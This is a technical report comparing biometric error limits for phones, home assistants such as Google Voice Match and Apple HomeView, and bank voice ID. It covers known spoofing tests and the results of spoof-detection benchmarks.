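Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords* puts the chance that a random person could unlock someone's iPhone with Face ID at less than 1 in 1 million. The figure has hardly changed since Apple's *Face ID Security* (2017), written when the system was new. If the owner enrols a second appearance, the limit doubles to 1 in 500,000. The limit for Touch ID, the fingerprint reader, is 1 in 50,000 with one enrolled finger and 1 in 10,000 with five. Both increases match the earlier approximation N × FMR.

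These figures are for strangers. Apple warns that a false match is more likely for twins and siblings who look like the owner, and for children under 13, whose features may not have fully developed. Letting Face ID work with a mask on raises the risk further for both groups. Apple gives no figures for these risks and recommends a passcode to anyone worried about them. 9to5Mac's *Mother shows how her iPhone X can be unlocked* describes a ten-year-old who could reliably open his mother's phone with his face. One family can't establish a rate, but her son was the person most likely to pick up her phone, and his chance of a false match was close to 1.

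The phone requires the passcode after five failed matches, after a restart, and after 48 hours without an unlock. It also requires the passcode for certain actions, such as erasing the device or changing the passcode settings, even when the face matches. Face ID is therefore a faster alternative to the passcode for routine unlocking, and an owner it rejects loses only a few seconds, which makes a very strict threshold practical. Apple doesn't publish a false rejection rate alongside the 1 in 1 million figure, or describe the test that produced that figure.

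### Android's three classes

Android's *Measure biometric unlock security* summarises the rules for Android phone makers. Every face, fingerprint or iris lock must belong to one of three classes. All three have the same limits on ordinary errors, with a false acceptance rate of at most 1 in 50,000 and a false rejection rate of at most 10%. The classes differ in how often a spoof succeeds and how well the phone protects the recogniser from tampering.

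| Class | Spoofs accepted overall | What it may unlock | When the phone requires a PIN, pattern or password |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Up to 7% | The phone and apps, including the apps' cryptographic keys | After 72 hours at most |
| 2 | 7–20% | The phone and apps, but not those keys | After 24 hours at most, 4 idle hours or 3 failed attempts |
| 1 | 20–30% | The phone only | As for Class 2 |

A bank's app can thus rely on a Class 3 lock but not on a Class 1 lock, even if both wrongly accept strangers at the same low rate. This false acceptance rate alone doesn't show which of the two a printed photograph can open.

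Even in Class 3, Android allows one kind of spoof to succeed up to 40% of the time, although it strongly recommends a limit of 7%. The test requires only ten people and ten attempts on each. Google recommends enough attempts for a margin of error of 5 percentage points, so a measured rate of 7% could mean a true rate anywhere from 2% to 12%. According to Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs*, critics argued that Google should call a lock strong only if it accepts closer to 1% of spoofs.

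Android has a separate rule for "trust agents", programs that use weaker signs that the owner is present. Since Android 10, they can only keep an unlocked phone open for longer, not unlock a locked one.

### How many people it takes to support a limit

The rule of three gives the number of independent impostor comparisons needed to support a limit. The number of people needed depends on how strictly the tester interprets "independent". A group of n people forms n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a few hundred people produce tens of thousands of comparisons, but each person appears in hundreds of them. If nobody may appear twice, every comparison requires two new people.

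| FMR to support | Impostor comparisons without a match | People needed, using every pair | People needed, if nobody appears twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | about 245 | 60,000 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 150,000 | about 550 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | about 2,450 | 6,000,000 |

The FIDO Alliance is an industry group that develops standards for signing in without passwords, and accredited laboratories test products for its certificates. Its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) uses every pair of people tested. At the upper levels, BioLevel 1+ and 2+, a laboratory tests at least 245 people, who form 29,890 pairs. The product must have a false acceptance rate below 1 in 10,000 and a false rejection rate below 5%. Both limits apply to whole transactions, not single tries.

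At BioLevels 1 and 2, the laboratory needs 25 people, who form 300 pairs, and tests against limits of 1% and 7%. The supplier must also document a false acceptance rate of 1 in 10,000 or better from its own data. The laboratory checks that its own results are consistent with this claim, but it can't confirm the claim with so few people. At levels 1 and 1+, the system may accept up to 15% of each kind of spoof, and at levels 2 and 2+, up to 7%.

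Few tests end without errors, so FIDO also has a method for tests that produce them. The laboratory draws 245 people at random from the 245 it tested, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the error rate. It does this at least 1,000 times. The product passes if 80% of the recalculated rates are below the limit. In FIDO's simulation, with five transactions per person and 298,900 comparisons, a product could pass with 23 false acceptances, a rate of 1 in 13,000. A product whose true rate is exactly at the limit would pass roughly one time in five.

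Resampling people rather than pairs is sensible. If most of the errors involve a few people with easily confused faces, the recalculated rates vary widely, and the product has to make fewer errors to pass. But resampling can't provide this protection when there are no errors, and FIDO then applies the rule of three to the 29,890 pairs as if they were independent.

Suppose, as an invented example, that one person in 500 has a face that the software matches with 5% of all other people, and that it never confuses anyone else. The FMR over random pairs is then about 1 in 5,000, twice the limit. A test with 29,890 independent comparisons would have only about a 0.25% chance of finding no false matches. But if the comparisons come from pairing 245 people with each other, there is a 61% chance that nobody in the group has such a face, and the test would then find no false matches.

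The choice of participants also makes the test easier. The FIDO Alliance excludes anyone under 18 and advises against including identical twins. Participants must be familiar with the product and motivated to succeed, and laboratories don't necessarily test surroundings that would cause more false rejections. These conditions suit a phone lock for adults better than a device that a whole family uses from across a room.

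FIDO's rule for owners who enrol several fingers is useful for shared devices. The chance that a stranger matches any of the fingers must be at most 1 in 10,000, and FIDO calculates it with the same formula as the chance that a stranger matches any of N enrolled people. A household assistant with six enrolled users would need a false match rate of 1 in 60,000 per template to meet this limit. A test to support that rate would take 180,000 comparisons, or about 600 people if the tester compared every pair.

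### NIST's rules for sign-in, and its ban on voice

NIST (2025) set the current rules for signing in to US government online services in SP 800-63B-4. For biometrics, the chapter *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* requires an FMR of 1 in 10,000 or better, measured with impostors who make no effort to deceive, and recommends an FNMR below 5%. The previous FMR limit was 1 in 1,000. Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* attributed the change, then a draft, to better technology and a wish to align with other standards, such as FIDO's.

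NIST's FMR limit applies to every demographic group, and testers must consider at least sex and skin tone where these affect performance. Tests therefore need many more people. If a tester divides people by two sexes and three bands of skin tone, each of the six groups needs about 245 people, or 1,470 in total. A FIDO test of 245 people might include 122 women, who form 7,381 pairs. Even with no false matches, those pairs would support an FMR for women of only about 1 in 2,500. FIDO's check of demographic groups is optional and covers only false rejections, so a FIDO certificate doesn't show that a product meets NIST's requirement.

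NIST also requires a fixed threshold because, it says, adjusting the threshold for each group isn't feasible. Taken literally, the rule would also exclude a threshold that changes with the request, which the cost calculation for playlists and payments recommends. However, NIST's stated reason doesn't apply to that case.

Under these rules, a face or fingerprint must be used together with a physical authenticator, such as a phone or security key that holds a secret, and the service must always offer a way to sign in without biometrics. NIST explains that developers usually choose a threshold with a low FMR because a rejected user can try again or use another method. The physical authenticator also makes a false match less harmful, since an impostor with a matching face still needs the owner's device.

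NIST's rule on voice makes no exception for accurate recognisers: "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used." It appears among the requirements on spoofing, which suggests that NIST was more concerned about copied voices than accidental matches. The FIDO Alliance has procedures for testing voice recognisers against spoofs, so standards bodies don't agree that voice is unusable. NIST's rules don't bind the maker of a home speaker, but they do mean that a voice that opens someone's messages at home couldn't be used to sign in to a government website, even as one of two factors.

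Two further rules are hard to apply to an assistant that watches a room. The first allows a face system with adequate spoof detection ten failures in a row. The system must then wait at least 30 seconds before each new attempt, and it must switch off face recognition after 100 failures. At an FMR of 1 in 10,000, an impostor who used all 100 attempts would have at most about a 1% chance of getting in if the attempts were independent. EgoMem checks faces every 2 seconds, so a visitor would reach ten failures in 20 seconds. Applying the rule would therefore lock out the owner whenever a friend came round. Without the rule, the chance of a false match would grow for as long as the visitor stayed.

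The second rule is that the user must also show intent through a deliberate act, such as pressing a button. NIST points out that a phone's front camera may capture a face while the owner is doing something else. The rule would help when a guest speaks while Emily sits silently in front of EgoMem's camera, since her face is a correct match but she hasn't asked for anything.

### Accuracy on posed photographs

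NIST's face recognition evaluation shows that good software can meet strict error limits when the pictures are good. On photographs from border crossings, an algorithm from the company Iris ID rejected 1.08% of genuine pairs at a false match rate of 1 in 1 million. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that this result, from early 2026, ranked 112th among more than 350 algorithms. Those that did at least as well included algorithms from the leading developers, such as QazSmartVision, STCon and Viante.

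The best algorithms had reached lower rates than that years before on other kinds of photograph. Biometric Update's *Deep Glint and VisionLabs lead latest NIST biometric facial verification report* gave the best FNMRs in August 2020 as 0.25% to 0.35%, at an FMR of 1 in 1 million for visa photographs and 1 in 100,000 for police mugshots. The FaceNet model that Ahmed and Imtiaz tested had an FNMR of 8.6% at a much looser FMR of 1 in 1,000. Part of the gap comes from the different photographs, but a developer who takes a face model from a free library still shouldn't assume that it performs like the ones NIST ranks.

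NIST's photographs are also much easier to match than images from a camera on a living-room shelf. Visa portraits and mugshots follow standards for lighting, sharpness and camera angle. Border and kiosk images are less uniform, and Neurotechnology, a supplier that takes part in the evaluation, notes that some contain more than one face, but the travellers are standing at a checkpoint and want to get through. A room camera captures people from the side, at a distance and while they are watching television.

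### Should assistants meet the same limits?

The main reason to hold a home assistant to a phone's error limit is that both can give access to the same data. If either device can read out Beth's messages, a curious visitor will try whichever is easier. A phone that unlocks for one stranger in a million does little to protect those messages if the assistant accepts one in fifty. By this reasoning, the assistant's limit per comparison should be stricter than the phone's, because it also compares strangers with several templates and may check them repeatedly.

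Phone locks have an easier task than assistants. Android's procedure for testing face unlock enrols a face in bright light, 20 to 80 centimetres from the phone, and the owner is holding the device and wants it to open. An assistant has to work with whatever images or sound it picks up. Current voice recognisers are also far from meeting these limits. Even the better recogniser in the year-long voice test by Zhang and colleagues had an FMR of about 2%, a thousand times Android's limit for phones, and it still rejected some rightful speakers on the first day. A home speaker that had to meet Android's limit by voice alone would probably reject its owners so often that they would stop using the feature.

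Some requests don't justify such refusals. If an assistant required a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 before playing Anna's favourite album, it would regularly annoy her to prevent an error that few people would mind.

This is a good argument for exempting playlists, but not for lowering the standard for messages. Phone makers don't apply one standard to everything. Apple requires the passcode to erase an iPhone, however well the face matches, and Android doesn't let apps use its weakest locks. A developer of an assistant could similarly accept a voice match for music but require an unlocked phone for the inbox. The strict limit would then apply to the phone, which can meet it. Android's rule for trust agents suggests a less tiresome version, in which unlocking the phone opens the inbox and a matching voice keeps it open for the next few minutes.

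All of these limits are for people chosen at random, but many of the people in a home are relatives, including some covered by Apple's warnings and FIDO's exclusions. To publish a meaningful limit for a household, a supplier would have to test relatives separately. Supporting an FMR of 1 in 100 between sisters, for example, would require only about 300 pairs, each from a different family, with no matches.

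## Home speakers and displays that tell family members apart

Identifying users is harder for speakers and displays in shared rooms than for phones, because several people use them, often from across the room, and many of those users are related. With Google's Voice Match, a matching voice is enough to open personal data. Apple's HomeView, a small display that went on sale in November 2026, also checks for the person's phone. Google's *Set up and manage Voice Match for your home or devices*, an older Google help page and MacRumors' *Apple HomeView* describe the main features.

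| | Google Voice Match | Apple HomeView |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises people by | Voice, and also face on the Nest Hub Max display | Face and voice |
| Number of people | Up to six per device | Up to six |
| A match opens | Calendar, email and personal media | Messages, calendar, reminders, video calls and the location app Find My |
| Phone needed for a personal request | No | Yes, a recently unlocked iPhone or iPad on the same Wi-Fi |
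| Other people can use | Music and video services that enrolled people have linked | Music, timers, weather, shared photos and smart home controls |

Apple's new speaker, the HomePod mini 2, can tell up to six users apart by voice and connect a request with the recognised person's messages, calendar, reminders and music preferences, according to *Apple HomePod mini 2 uses voice biometrics to personalize Siri AI* (Jadhav, 2026). Amazon's Alexa can also recognise enrolled users by voice and, on some displays, by face.

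### Google's warning about similar voices

People enrol in Voice Match through an app on their phone, and each voice profile belongs to one Google account. According to Google's older help page for Google Assistant, Google creates a voice model (the template) and stores it on the household's devices. When someone speaks, the device sends the model to Google's servers, which compare it with the speaker's voice. If they match, the device gives that person's "personal results". If not, it treats the speaker as a guest.

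Google warns on the same page that "a voice that sounds like yours might be able to access your personal results". Its examples are sending an email and viewing a calendar, so the warning covers acting in someone's name as well as reading their data. Google advises anyone uncomfortable with this to turn personal results off.

The warning does not appear in Google's household instructions for Gemini for Home, its newer home assistant, or in its instructions for managing Voice Match across an account. Neither set of instructions describes a new check that would remove the risk. Any gate that accepts voices above a similarity threshold can accept a similar voice, so owners should assume that the warning still applies.

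None of the three pages gives an error rate, so an owner can't tell whether "might" means one request in 20 or one in 20,000. A family can estimate the rate roughly with its own test. If a sister asks for the owner's calendar 30 times, on different days and from different parts of the room, and the device never reads it out, her chance of success is probably below 10% per request. This is weak evidence by laboratory standards, but the test includes the person most likely to be mistaken for the owner, whom a test on random strangers would leave out.

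Inactive voice models expire after 12 months. This should eventually remove those of former flatmates, which would otherwise give each visitor another chance of a false match. Expiry doesn't update the remaining models, which match their users less well as voices change over time. Users can record their voice again, but they have to know that they need to.

### Access without a recognition error

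Google's devices can reveal one person's data to someone else without misidentifying anyone. If nobody has linked a voice to a Google Assistant device and the person who set it up allows personal results, anyone can get that person's results. Turning off Voice Match also turns off personal results, but the owner can turn them back on without turning on Voice Match. In both cases the device doesn't check who is speaking, so a more accurate recogniser would make no difference.

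A complaint that a speaker read out someone else's calendar is evidence of a false match only if the calendar's owner had enrolled and Voice Match was on. Otherwise, the remedy is a safer default setting or a clearer explanation during setup.

A home can also gain new identity checks without anyone deciding to add them. If someone turns off Voice Match or Face Match for one device, Google keeps the voice and face patterns in the home and enables both features on new compatible devices. A person who turned off recognition on the hallway display could find it active on the next display the family buys.

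Google deliberately lets people share media accounts on its speakers and displays. When a guest asks for music or a YouTube video, the assistant uses the default music service or YouTube account of whoever set up Voice Match first. Enrolled members who haven't linked a music or streaming service also use someone else's. Google acknowledges that this might change the owner's media history and recommendations. This is a mild form of the contamination that a false match causes, except that here the assistant has correctly identified the speaker as a guest.

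Google treats refusing to play a guest's song as worse than letting it skew the owner's recommendations. Most families would probably agree, though videos can be more sensitive than songs. A viewing history may reveal an illness or a religious doubt, and recommendations based on it could hint at either.

### How HomeView recognises people

Apple announced on 13 October 2026 that the HomeView display recognises users by their faces, but the title of AppleInsider's *No biometrics are needed for HomeView to show a user's personal data* (2026) suggests that it doesn't.

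*Here's how HomeView's facial recognition works* (Miller, 2026) relays what Apple representatives told John Gruber of the blog Daring Fireball. HomeView doesn't have Face ID. It recognises someone by voice or face only if they have recently unlocked their registered personal device and that device is on the home's Wi-Fi. MacRumors adds that HomeView shows personal content only when the user is actively in front of it and it recognises their face.

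HomeView uses biometrics, but a biometric match isn't enough on its own. AppleInsider's title is wrong if taken literally, although its summary agrees with the other accounts that HomeView shows personal content if it recognises the user and that it relies on the user's other Apple devices.

HomeView has an ordinary video-call camera rather than Face ID, which measures the depth of a face with infrared light. Apple's false-match rate of less than 1 in 1 million for an iPhone therefore doesn't apply to HomeView, and MacRumors' detailed account of the display gives no error rate.

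It's also unclear whether HomeView must match both face and voice, or only one of them, when someone asks a question aloud. MacRumors writes that it authenticates people using voice and the camera, but Apple's representatives spoke of voice or face. As with EgoMem, the error rates depend on which rule applies. If voice alone is enough for a spoken answer, a visitor who sounds like the owner could get an answer without looking like the owner.

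HomeView's requirement that users stand in front of the screen should help recognition, because their faces appear larger and better lit than those of people on a sofa, making the images more like those from a phone. But the display changes from a household screen to a personal one when it recognises a face, apparently without waiting for a request. Apple suggests mounting one model in an entryway or hallway, where people walk past it many times a day. If a relative passed 50 times in a day, with an independent 0.1% chance of being mistaken for the owner each time, the chance of at least one false match that day would be 4.9%. The rule that users must be "actively" in front of the display may reduce this risk, depending on how HomeView detects that they are.

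### What the phone check prevents

The phone check works best when the owner is out. In the earlier example with six people enrolled and a false match rate (FMR) of 1%, a visitor had a 5.9% chance of matching somebody. If only two of the six are at home with recently unlocked phones, the chance of a match that opens anything falls to 2.0%. If all six have gone out with their phones, it falls to zero, and even a babysitter whom the device mistook for the owner would see no messages.

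The check gives much less protection against mix-ups between people who are at home together. Suppose Beth is reading on her phone in the bedroom while her sister Anna stands at the display in the kitchen. If HomeView mistakes Anna for Beth, Beth's phone satisfies the check, because it is on the Wi-Fi and she has just unlocked it. NIST's sign-in rules also combine a face with a physical device, but under those rules an impostor must get hold of the device, while HomeView only needs it to be somewhere in the house.

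The remaining protection depends on what Apple means by "recently". A two-minute limit would show that the owner is awake and using the phone, while a limit of several hours would show little more than that the phone is at home. Apple could also require the phone to be within a metre or two of the display. That would stop Anna, but also lock out Beth whenever she left her phone charging in another room.

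The phone requirement also limits who can become a recognised user. Blake (2026) reports in *Apple’s New HomeView Needs an iPhone 15 Pro or Newer* that the phone must support Apple's AI features, which means an iPhone 15 Pro or newer. A grandparent with an older phone or a child with no suitable device can use HomeView only as a guest, which is less convenient. The gate may also become less accurate, because rejecting a guest was harder than telling two members apart in the HyVox test.

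If a daughter has her own template, it will usually score higher than her mother's when she uses the device. If she doesn't, her mother's may be the closest match, and the device will identify her as her mother unless the score falls below the threshold.

Google lets parents set up Voice Match for a child's supervised account. It also advises homes with more than six members to prioritize people who need specific controls, such as children or guests. Google advises this so that they get an appropriate experience, but enrolling children may also help protect the adults' data.

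### A second person in the room

Even perfect recognition of the owner doesn't stop someone else from reading over their shoulder. IT之家's *全家共用一块屏幕，私人消息怎么办？* (2026), a Chinese report on Apple's interview with TechRadar, describes a test by the reporter Jacob Krol. While Krol was looking at messages on HomeView, his father came into the camera's view. The display immediately hid the personal information and showed it again only when Krol was alone in the picture.

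This is a useful protection that phones generally lack. Software that only counted faces would have done the same, though, so the result doesn't show that HomeView can tell a father from his son. Testing recognition would have required the father to stand alone in front of the display while his son's unlocked phone was in the house. The camera also can't see a visitor listening from the next room while HomeView reads a message aloud.

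HomeView fetches private content from the user's iPhone and doesn't store it permanently, so the content doesn't stay on the display when the owner leaves with the phone. A thief who took the display would therefore get much less than one who took an unlocked phone.

Apple also isolates the camera and microphone data from the rest of the system. *How Apple's HomeView Keeps Your Camera and Mic Data Private* (Qureshi, 2026) explains that a protected part of the chip processes the raw recordings and discards them. The operating system receives only limited information, such as confirmation that a recognised person is nearby. This prevents an app from recording the living room, but it can't correct a false match. If the protected part mistakes Anna for Beth, the operating system has no picture to check.

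Discarding the recordings is good for privacy but makes errors harder to investigate, because nobody can look at the image afterwards. The owner might still notice a mistake in the conversation history. Conversations that start on HomeView continue in an app on the user's other devices, so a visitor's questions would presumably appear on the phone of the person HomeView mistook them for. Beth could then find out that Anna had asked about Beth's appointments, but only after Anna had heard the answer.

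According to Blake's *Apple HomeView Anti-Spoofing Lockout Explained* (2026), HomeView asks the user to unlock their iPhone after it detects three attempts to fool it. Apple is also developing waiting periods of up to eight hours. HomeView counts only suspected spoofs, so a visiting friend wouldn't lock out the owner, which could happen under NIST's limit on failed attempts. But the rule doesn't stop a relative who uses their own face, since that isn't a spoof.

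### Relatives, children and short commands

Relatives tend to have throats, mouths and vocal folds of similar size and shape, which partly determine the pitch and tone of a voice. People who live together often share an accent, a speech rhythm and favourite phrases. Relatives also tend to look alike. A false match rate measured on random pairs of people therefore understates the risk that a device will mistake one family member for another.

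Suppose, as an invented example, that a recogniser wrongly accepts 0.1% of attempts by strangers and 5% of attempts by close relatives. If relatives make nine out of ten attempts by the wrong person, the average false match rate (FMR) in that home is 4.5%, or 45 times the rate for strangers. Whenever relatives make most of these attempts, their error rate largely determines the average, so improving the recogniser's performance on strangers would hardly help.

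A general speaker recogniser relies on differences that separate most people, which may not include those that distinguish two particular sisters. In *Improving Speaker Identification for Shared Devices by Adapting Embeddings to Speaker Subsets*, Amazon researchers added a small scoring model adapted to the members of each household. In simulated households of two to seven people with voices that were hard to tell apart, it reduced the equal error rate (EER) by 45% to 71%, which would bring an EER of 10% down to about 3% to 5.5%. The model learns from enrolled members' recordings, so it may help less against visiting relatives who haven't enrolled.

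Children's voices can cause both false matches and false rejections. Young brothers and sisters can sound very alike, because boys' and girls' voices differ much less before puberty than after it. A boy's voice drops by about an octave in his teens, so an assistant that keeps his old template may treat him as a guest or mistake him for his father. Recording the template again would help with both problems, but the family has to notice them first.

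FIDO's and Microsoft's tests left minors out, so they give no idea of how often this happens.

Short commands also make it harder to tell family members apart. "What's on my calendar?" lasts a second or two, and EvoSpeakerMem made many more errors on turns that short than on longer ones. MacRumors reports Apple's claim that HomeView's microphones pick up commands from across the room. Recognising the speaker at that distance is harder than recognising the words, because echo and noise obscure the small differences between two similar voices, while a speech recogniser can use the surrounding words to fill in an unclear one.

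A longer phrase, or a short exchange before the assistant opens anything, would give the software more evidence of who is speaking. People would find this tiresome for every request, but they might accept it before the first private request of the evening.

### The makers' case

Apple's representatives told Gruber that the company presumes the home is safe. Under the cost rule, this means assuming that few people who use the display are impostors. That is reasonable for burglars and strangers, who rarely use a family's display.

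A home can be safe from outsiders without giving its members any privacy from each other. A teenager may want to keep messages from a parent, and someone planning to leave a partner may have far more to fear from that partner than from a thief. The parent or partner has many opportunities to try the display and knows enough about the owner's life to understand what they find.

A better argument for the makers is that even a mediocre recogniser prevents most of the disclosures to visitors that would happen with no gate. Without one, a curious visitor who asks for personal results gets them every time. With the recogniser that Zhang and colleagues tested on real voices, a visitor to a two-person home would succeed only about 4% of the time.

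But some owners would keep personal results off if there were no gate. In a hypothetical 100 homes with two enrolled people each, 30 would leave personal results open to everyone without a gate and 70 would turn them off, so a visitor who asked in every home would get an answer in 30. With the gate, all 100 turn the feature on, and the visitor gets an answer in about 4. The gate reduces exposure as long as more than 4 of the 100 homes would have left everything open. A sister whom the software accepts 30% of the time would get an answer in 30 homes with or without the gate, so it doesn't reduce overall exposure to her in this example. The gate also shifts the risk from owners who chose to leave their results open to owners who turned them on because they trusted the gate.

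The makers are right to accept many errors for music, where mistakes do little harm. Google follows the same reasoning in letting guests use a member's music service.

Messages can be protected by a stronger check, a phone unlock, with little extra effort. Requiring an unlock for every request would defeat the purpose of a hands-free assistant, since people who had just unlocked their phones could read the messages there. HomeView avoids most of this effort by relying on an earlier unlock. It could still mistake one relative for another when both are at home, and a new unlock would prevent this for the requests that matter most. HomeView already prompts for one when it detects a possible spoof. It could do the same when two family members' scores are close, or before it sends a message in someone's name.

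## Voice identification at banks, and copied voices

Banks used voice identification to protect money before home assistants did, and journalists have publicly tested some of the banks' systems. In these tests, people or software imitated a customer's voice. The usual accuracy figures for speaker recognition don't cover such imitation.

### A twin on the telephone

HSBC introduced Voice ID for telephone banking in 2016. The following year, the BBC reporter Dan Simmons opened an account and enrolled his voice. His non-identical twin, Joe, then phoned the bank, mimicked Dan's voice and got into the account, as BBC News reported in *BBC fools HSBC voice recognition security system*. Joe couldn't withdraw money, but he could see balances and recent transactions and was offered the chance to transfer money between accounts, according to UPI's *Twin fools HSBC voice recognition security system*.

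Silicon UK quotes Joe as saying that the bank let him fail seven times before it accepted him on the eighth try. Even if all the tries were alike, one success in eight means the chance per try for this pair could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 41%. The number of tries allowed matters more. If the chance was one in eight each time, Joe would get in 33% of the time with three tries and 66% with eight. A limit of five failures, like the one on iPhones, would have stopped him.

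HSBC replied that twins have similar voiceprints but called Voice ID "a very secure method of authenticating customers", according to Biometric Update's *BBC reporter and his twin dupe HSBC voice ID recognition system*. The bank also promised to review the system's sensitivity.

### Synthetic voices in 2023

In 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox got into his own Lloyds Bank account with a synthetic copy of his voice, as he described in Vice's *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI-Generated Voice*. Futurism's account of the test mentions only one other check, a date of birth, which many people besides the customer may know. A Wall Street Journal reporter also fooled a bank's system with a synthetic voice. The two tests led Sherrod Brown, then chair of the US Senate's banking committee, to ask six large banks what they were doing about the problem, according to Biometric Update's *6 US banks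 buttonholed on voice biometrics*.

Both reporters used their own accounts, so nobody lost money, and two successes don't show how often such copies work. The successes are still more worrying than two accidental matches would be, because someone with a working copy has chosen the victim, rather than matching a customer by chance, and can use the copy again.

### What banks and regulators have changed

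OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025 that AI had "fully defeated" voiceprints as authentication and that accepting them was "crazy", as quoted in Transaction Intelligence's *The Wake-up Call* (2025). NIST's current sign-in rules ban voice comparison. Yet many banks and brokers kept using the technology, and some continued to make promises that the 2023 tests had already contradicted.

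In July 2026, Ulster Bank still told customers on its *Voice ID* page that "nobody can copy your voiceprint", and Fidelity, a US broker, called voice prints "a very strong level of security". Charles Schwab, another broker, lets customers access their accounts with a spoken phrase (*Schwab voice ID Service*). Halifax, whose brand is now changing to Lloyds, uses the same phrase in its *Voice ID* that Lloyds used in Cox's test, "My voice is my password". Callers can transfer money and pay bills through Halifax's automated telephone service. Halifax advises customers who speak through a synthesiser not to enrol, because some of these machines share a voice, but it tells all other customers that nobody else will be able to use their Voice ID.

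These banks may have added spoof detection or other checks that they don't advertise, and customers have little means of finding out. In a 2026 case (*DRN-6253088*), a man complained to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between UK customers and financial firms, that Halifax wouldn't enrol him in Voice ID or explain why. The ombudsman found that Halifax had acted fairly. He described voice as one of several checks and said it didn't suit some customers. He left the design of security systems to the bank's commercial judgment.

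Japan required securities firms to make customers use passkeys for online accounts by July 2026. With a passkey, the customer signs in by unlocking a secret key that stays on their device, so there is no voice or password to copy. Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren asked the US brokerage regulator to require passkeys too, in a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026). They also complained that fraudsters can move a customer's investments to another broker without the old broker checking with the customer. A better voice check wouldn't prevent such transfers. *New anti-deepfake rules ignore a key risk AI creates for banks* (Jakimenko, 2026) criticises the EU's AI Act for lacking rules on identity verification.

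### Why a low EER offers no assurance against copies

A speaker recogniser's equal error rate (EER) comes from tests with impostors who speak in their own voices. Shim, Jung and colleagues (2024) call them "purely casual impostors" in *a-DCF*. The tests include no copied voices, so a recogniser would get the same EER whether it accepted every copied voice or none.

A stricter threshold may not help much against copied voices. In the toy example at the start of the report, a threshold of 0.75 kept out all ten impostors, but a copied voice that scored 0.80 would pass. Raising the threshold to 0.82 would stop the copy but also reject seven of the ten genuine attempts. A better recogniser separates different people more cleanly by responding to the features that make a voice distinctive, but a good copy reproduces those features.

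### Detecting copies

Spoof detection is a separate test of whether a recording contains natural speech, whoever it sounds like. A spoof detector looks for traces left by speech synthesis, software that converts one voice into another, or playback of a recording. It can err by accepting a copy or by rejecting a real person.

The main public tests of detectors for spoofed voices are the ASVspoof challenges, which began in 2015. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 53 teams in the latest round. Almost 2,000 volunteers made the recordings with their own microphones, whereas earlier rounds used about 100 people in studio conditions. The organisers tested the detectors on 16 kinds of attack that differed from those in the training data. Seven were adversarial, meaning their makers had altered the speech to mislead the detector, the speaker recogniser or both.

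The organisers then invited the teams behind the five best detectors, among those allowed to use outside training data, to test them on other collections of recordings. Four teams accepted. Each collection contributed 3,000 genuine and 3,000 spoofed recordings.

| Test collection | EER of the four detectors |
|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.3–4.3% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.4–12.3% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 16.3–26.6% |
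| ASVspoof 2021, transmitted speech | 13.1–25.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfakes | 10.6–14.9% |
| In-the-Wild (public figures, from online media) | 6.9–14.7% |

Only one of the 20 results on other collections was below 10%. The first row already involved unfamiliar attacks, so new synthesis software can't be the whole explanation. The genuine recordings also changed, from amateur audiobook readings to other kinds of speech, and the detectors had probably learned some peculiarities of the audiobooks. Old attacks weren't necessarily easy to detect either. Among teams restricted to the supplied training data, the hardest attack came from a legacy synthesiser that joins pieces of recorded speech.

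Training on more collections helped only partly. Wang and colleagues trained one detector on different combinations of data and tested it on 14 collections. The best combination had an EER of 12.7% on all 14 combined, but its EER on individual collections ranged from 1.6% to 25.9%. The system described in *Joint Optimization of ASV and CM tasks* (2026), which was entered in a different challenge, also did notably worse on the final test set than on the earlier one, possibly because the conditions were unfamiliar.

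These figures understate the errors likely in practice, because each EER is calculated at the ideal threshold for that collection. In ASVspoof 5, the detector with the lowest minimum cost did no better at the threshold fixed in advance than accepting or rejecting everything. Its scores were apparently probabilities, while the threshold was meant for log-likelihood ratios. Converting the scores with a standard formula removed most of the problem, but a developer has to notice the mismatch first.

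Audio processing can also cause a detector to mistake real speech for synthetic speech. Wang and colleagues point out that compression by neural networks leaves traces like those of synthesis, and that neural noise reduction might do the same. A home speaker that cleans up sound from across the room could therefore be more likely to reject its owner's voice as fake.

### A cost for three kinds of speaker

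A gate with a spoof detector still has only two choices, to accept or refuse, but it now faces three kinds of speaker: the rightful user, an ordinary impostor and a spoof. Shim and colleagues extend NIST's two-class detection cost to cover all three. They call the result a-DCF, for architecture-agnostic detection cost function, because it applies to any system that produces a single score:

cost = C_FNM × p × FNMR + C_FM × p_imp × FMR + C_spoof × p_spoof × S

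p, p_imp and p_spoof are the expected shares of requests from the rightful user, ordinary impostors and spoofs, and they add up to 1. S is the share of spoofs the system accepts. Each kind of error has its own penalty. If p_spoof is zero, the formula becomes NIST's.

The expected share of spoofs can change which system is better. Shim and colleagues compared two single-model systems. The first had an equal error rate of 1.82% against ordinary impostors and 0.58% against spoofs, and the second had 1.27% and 1.23%. Assuming 5% spoofs and 1% ordinary impostors, the first system had the lower minimum cost, 0.022 against 0.027. Assuming 1% of each, the second had the lower minimum cost, 0.042 against 0.058.

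Voice copying can also change the best threshold. Suppose an assistant reads messages, and accepting the wrong person does 50 times as much harm as refusing the right one. The owner makes 90% of requests. The error rates below are invented. In the first cost column, the other 10% of requests come from ordinary impostors. In the second, 9% do and 1% come from copied voices.

| Threshold | Owner refused | Impostors accepted | Copies accepted | Cost without copies | Cost with copies |
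|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 1% | 60% | 0.068 | 0.363 |
| 0.6 | 5% | 0.2% | 40% | 0.055 | 0.254 |
| 0.7 | 15% | 0.05% | 10% | 0.138 | 0.187 |

At a threshold of 0.6, for example, the expected loss without copies is 0.9 × 5% + 50 × 0.1 × 0.2%, or 0.055. With copies it is 0.045 + 0.009 + 0.200. Copies add the last term, so they account for most of the loss even though they make up only 1% of requests. The best threshold moves from 0.6 to 0.7, which rejects the owner about one time in seven. This change happens once copies make up about one request in 180.

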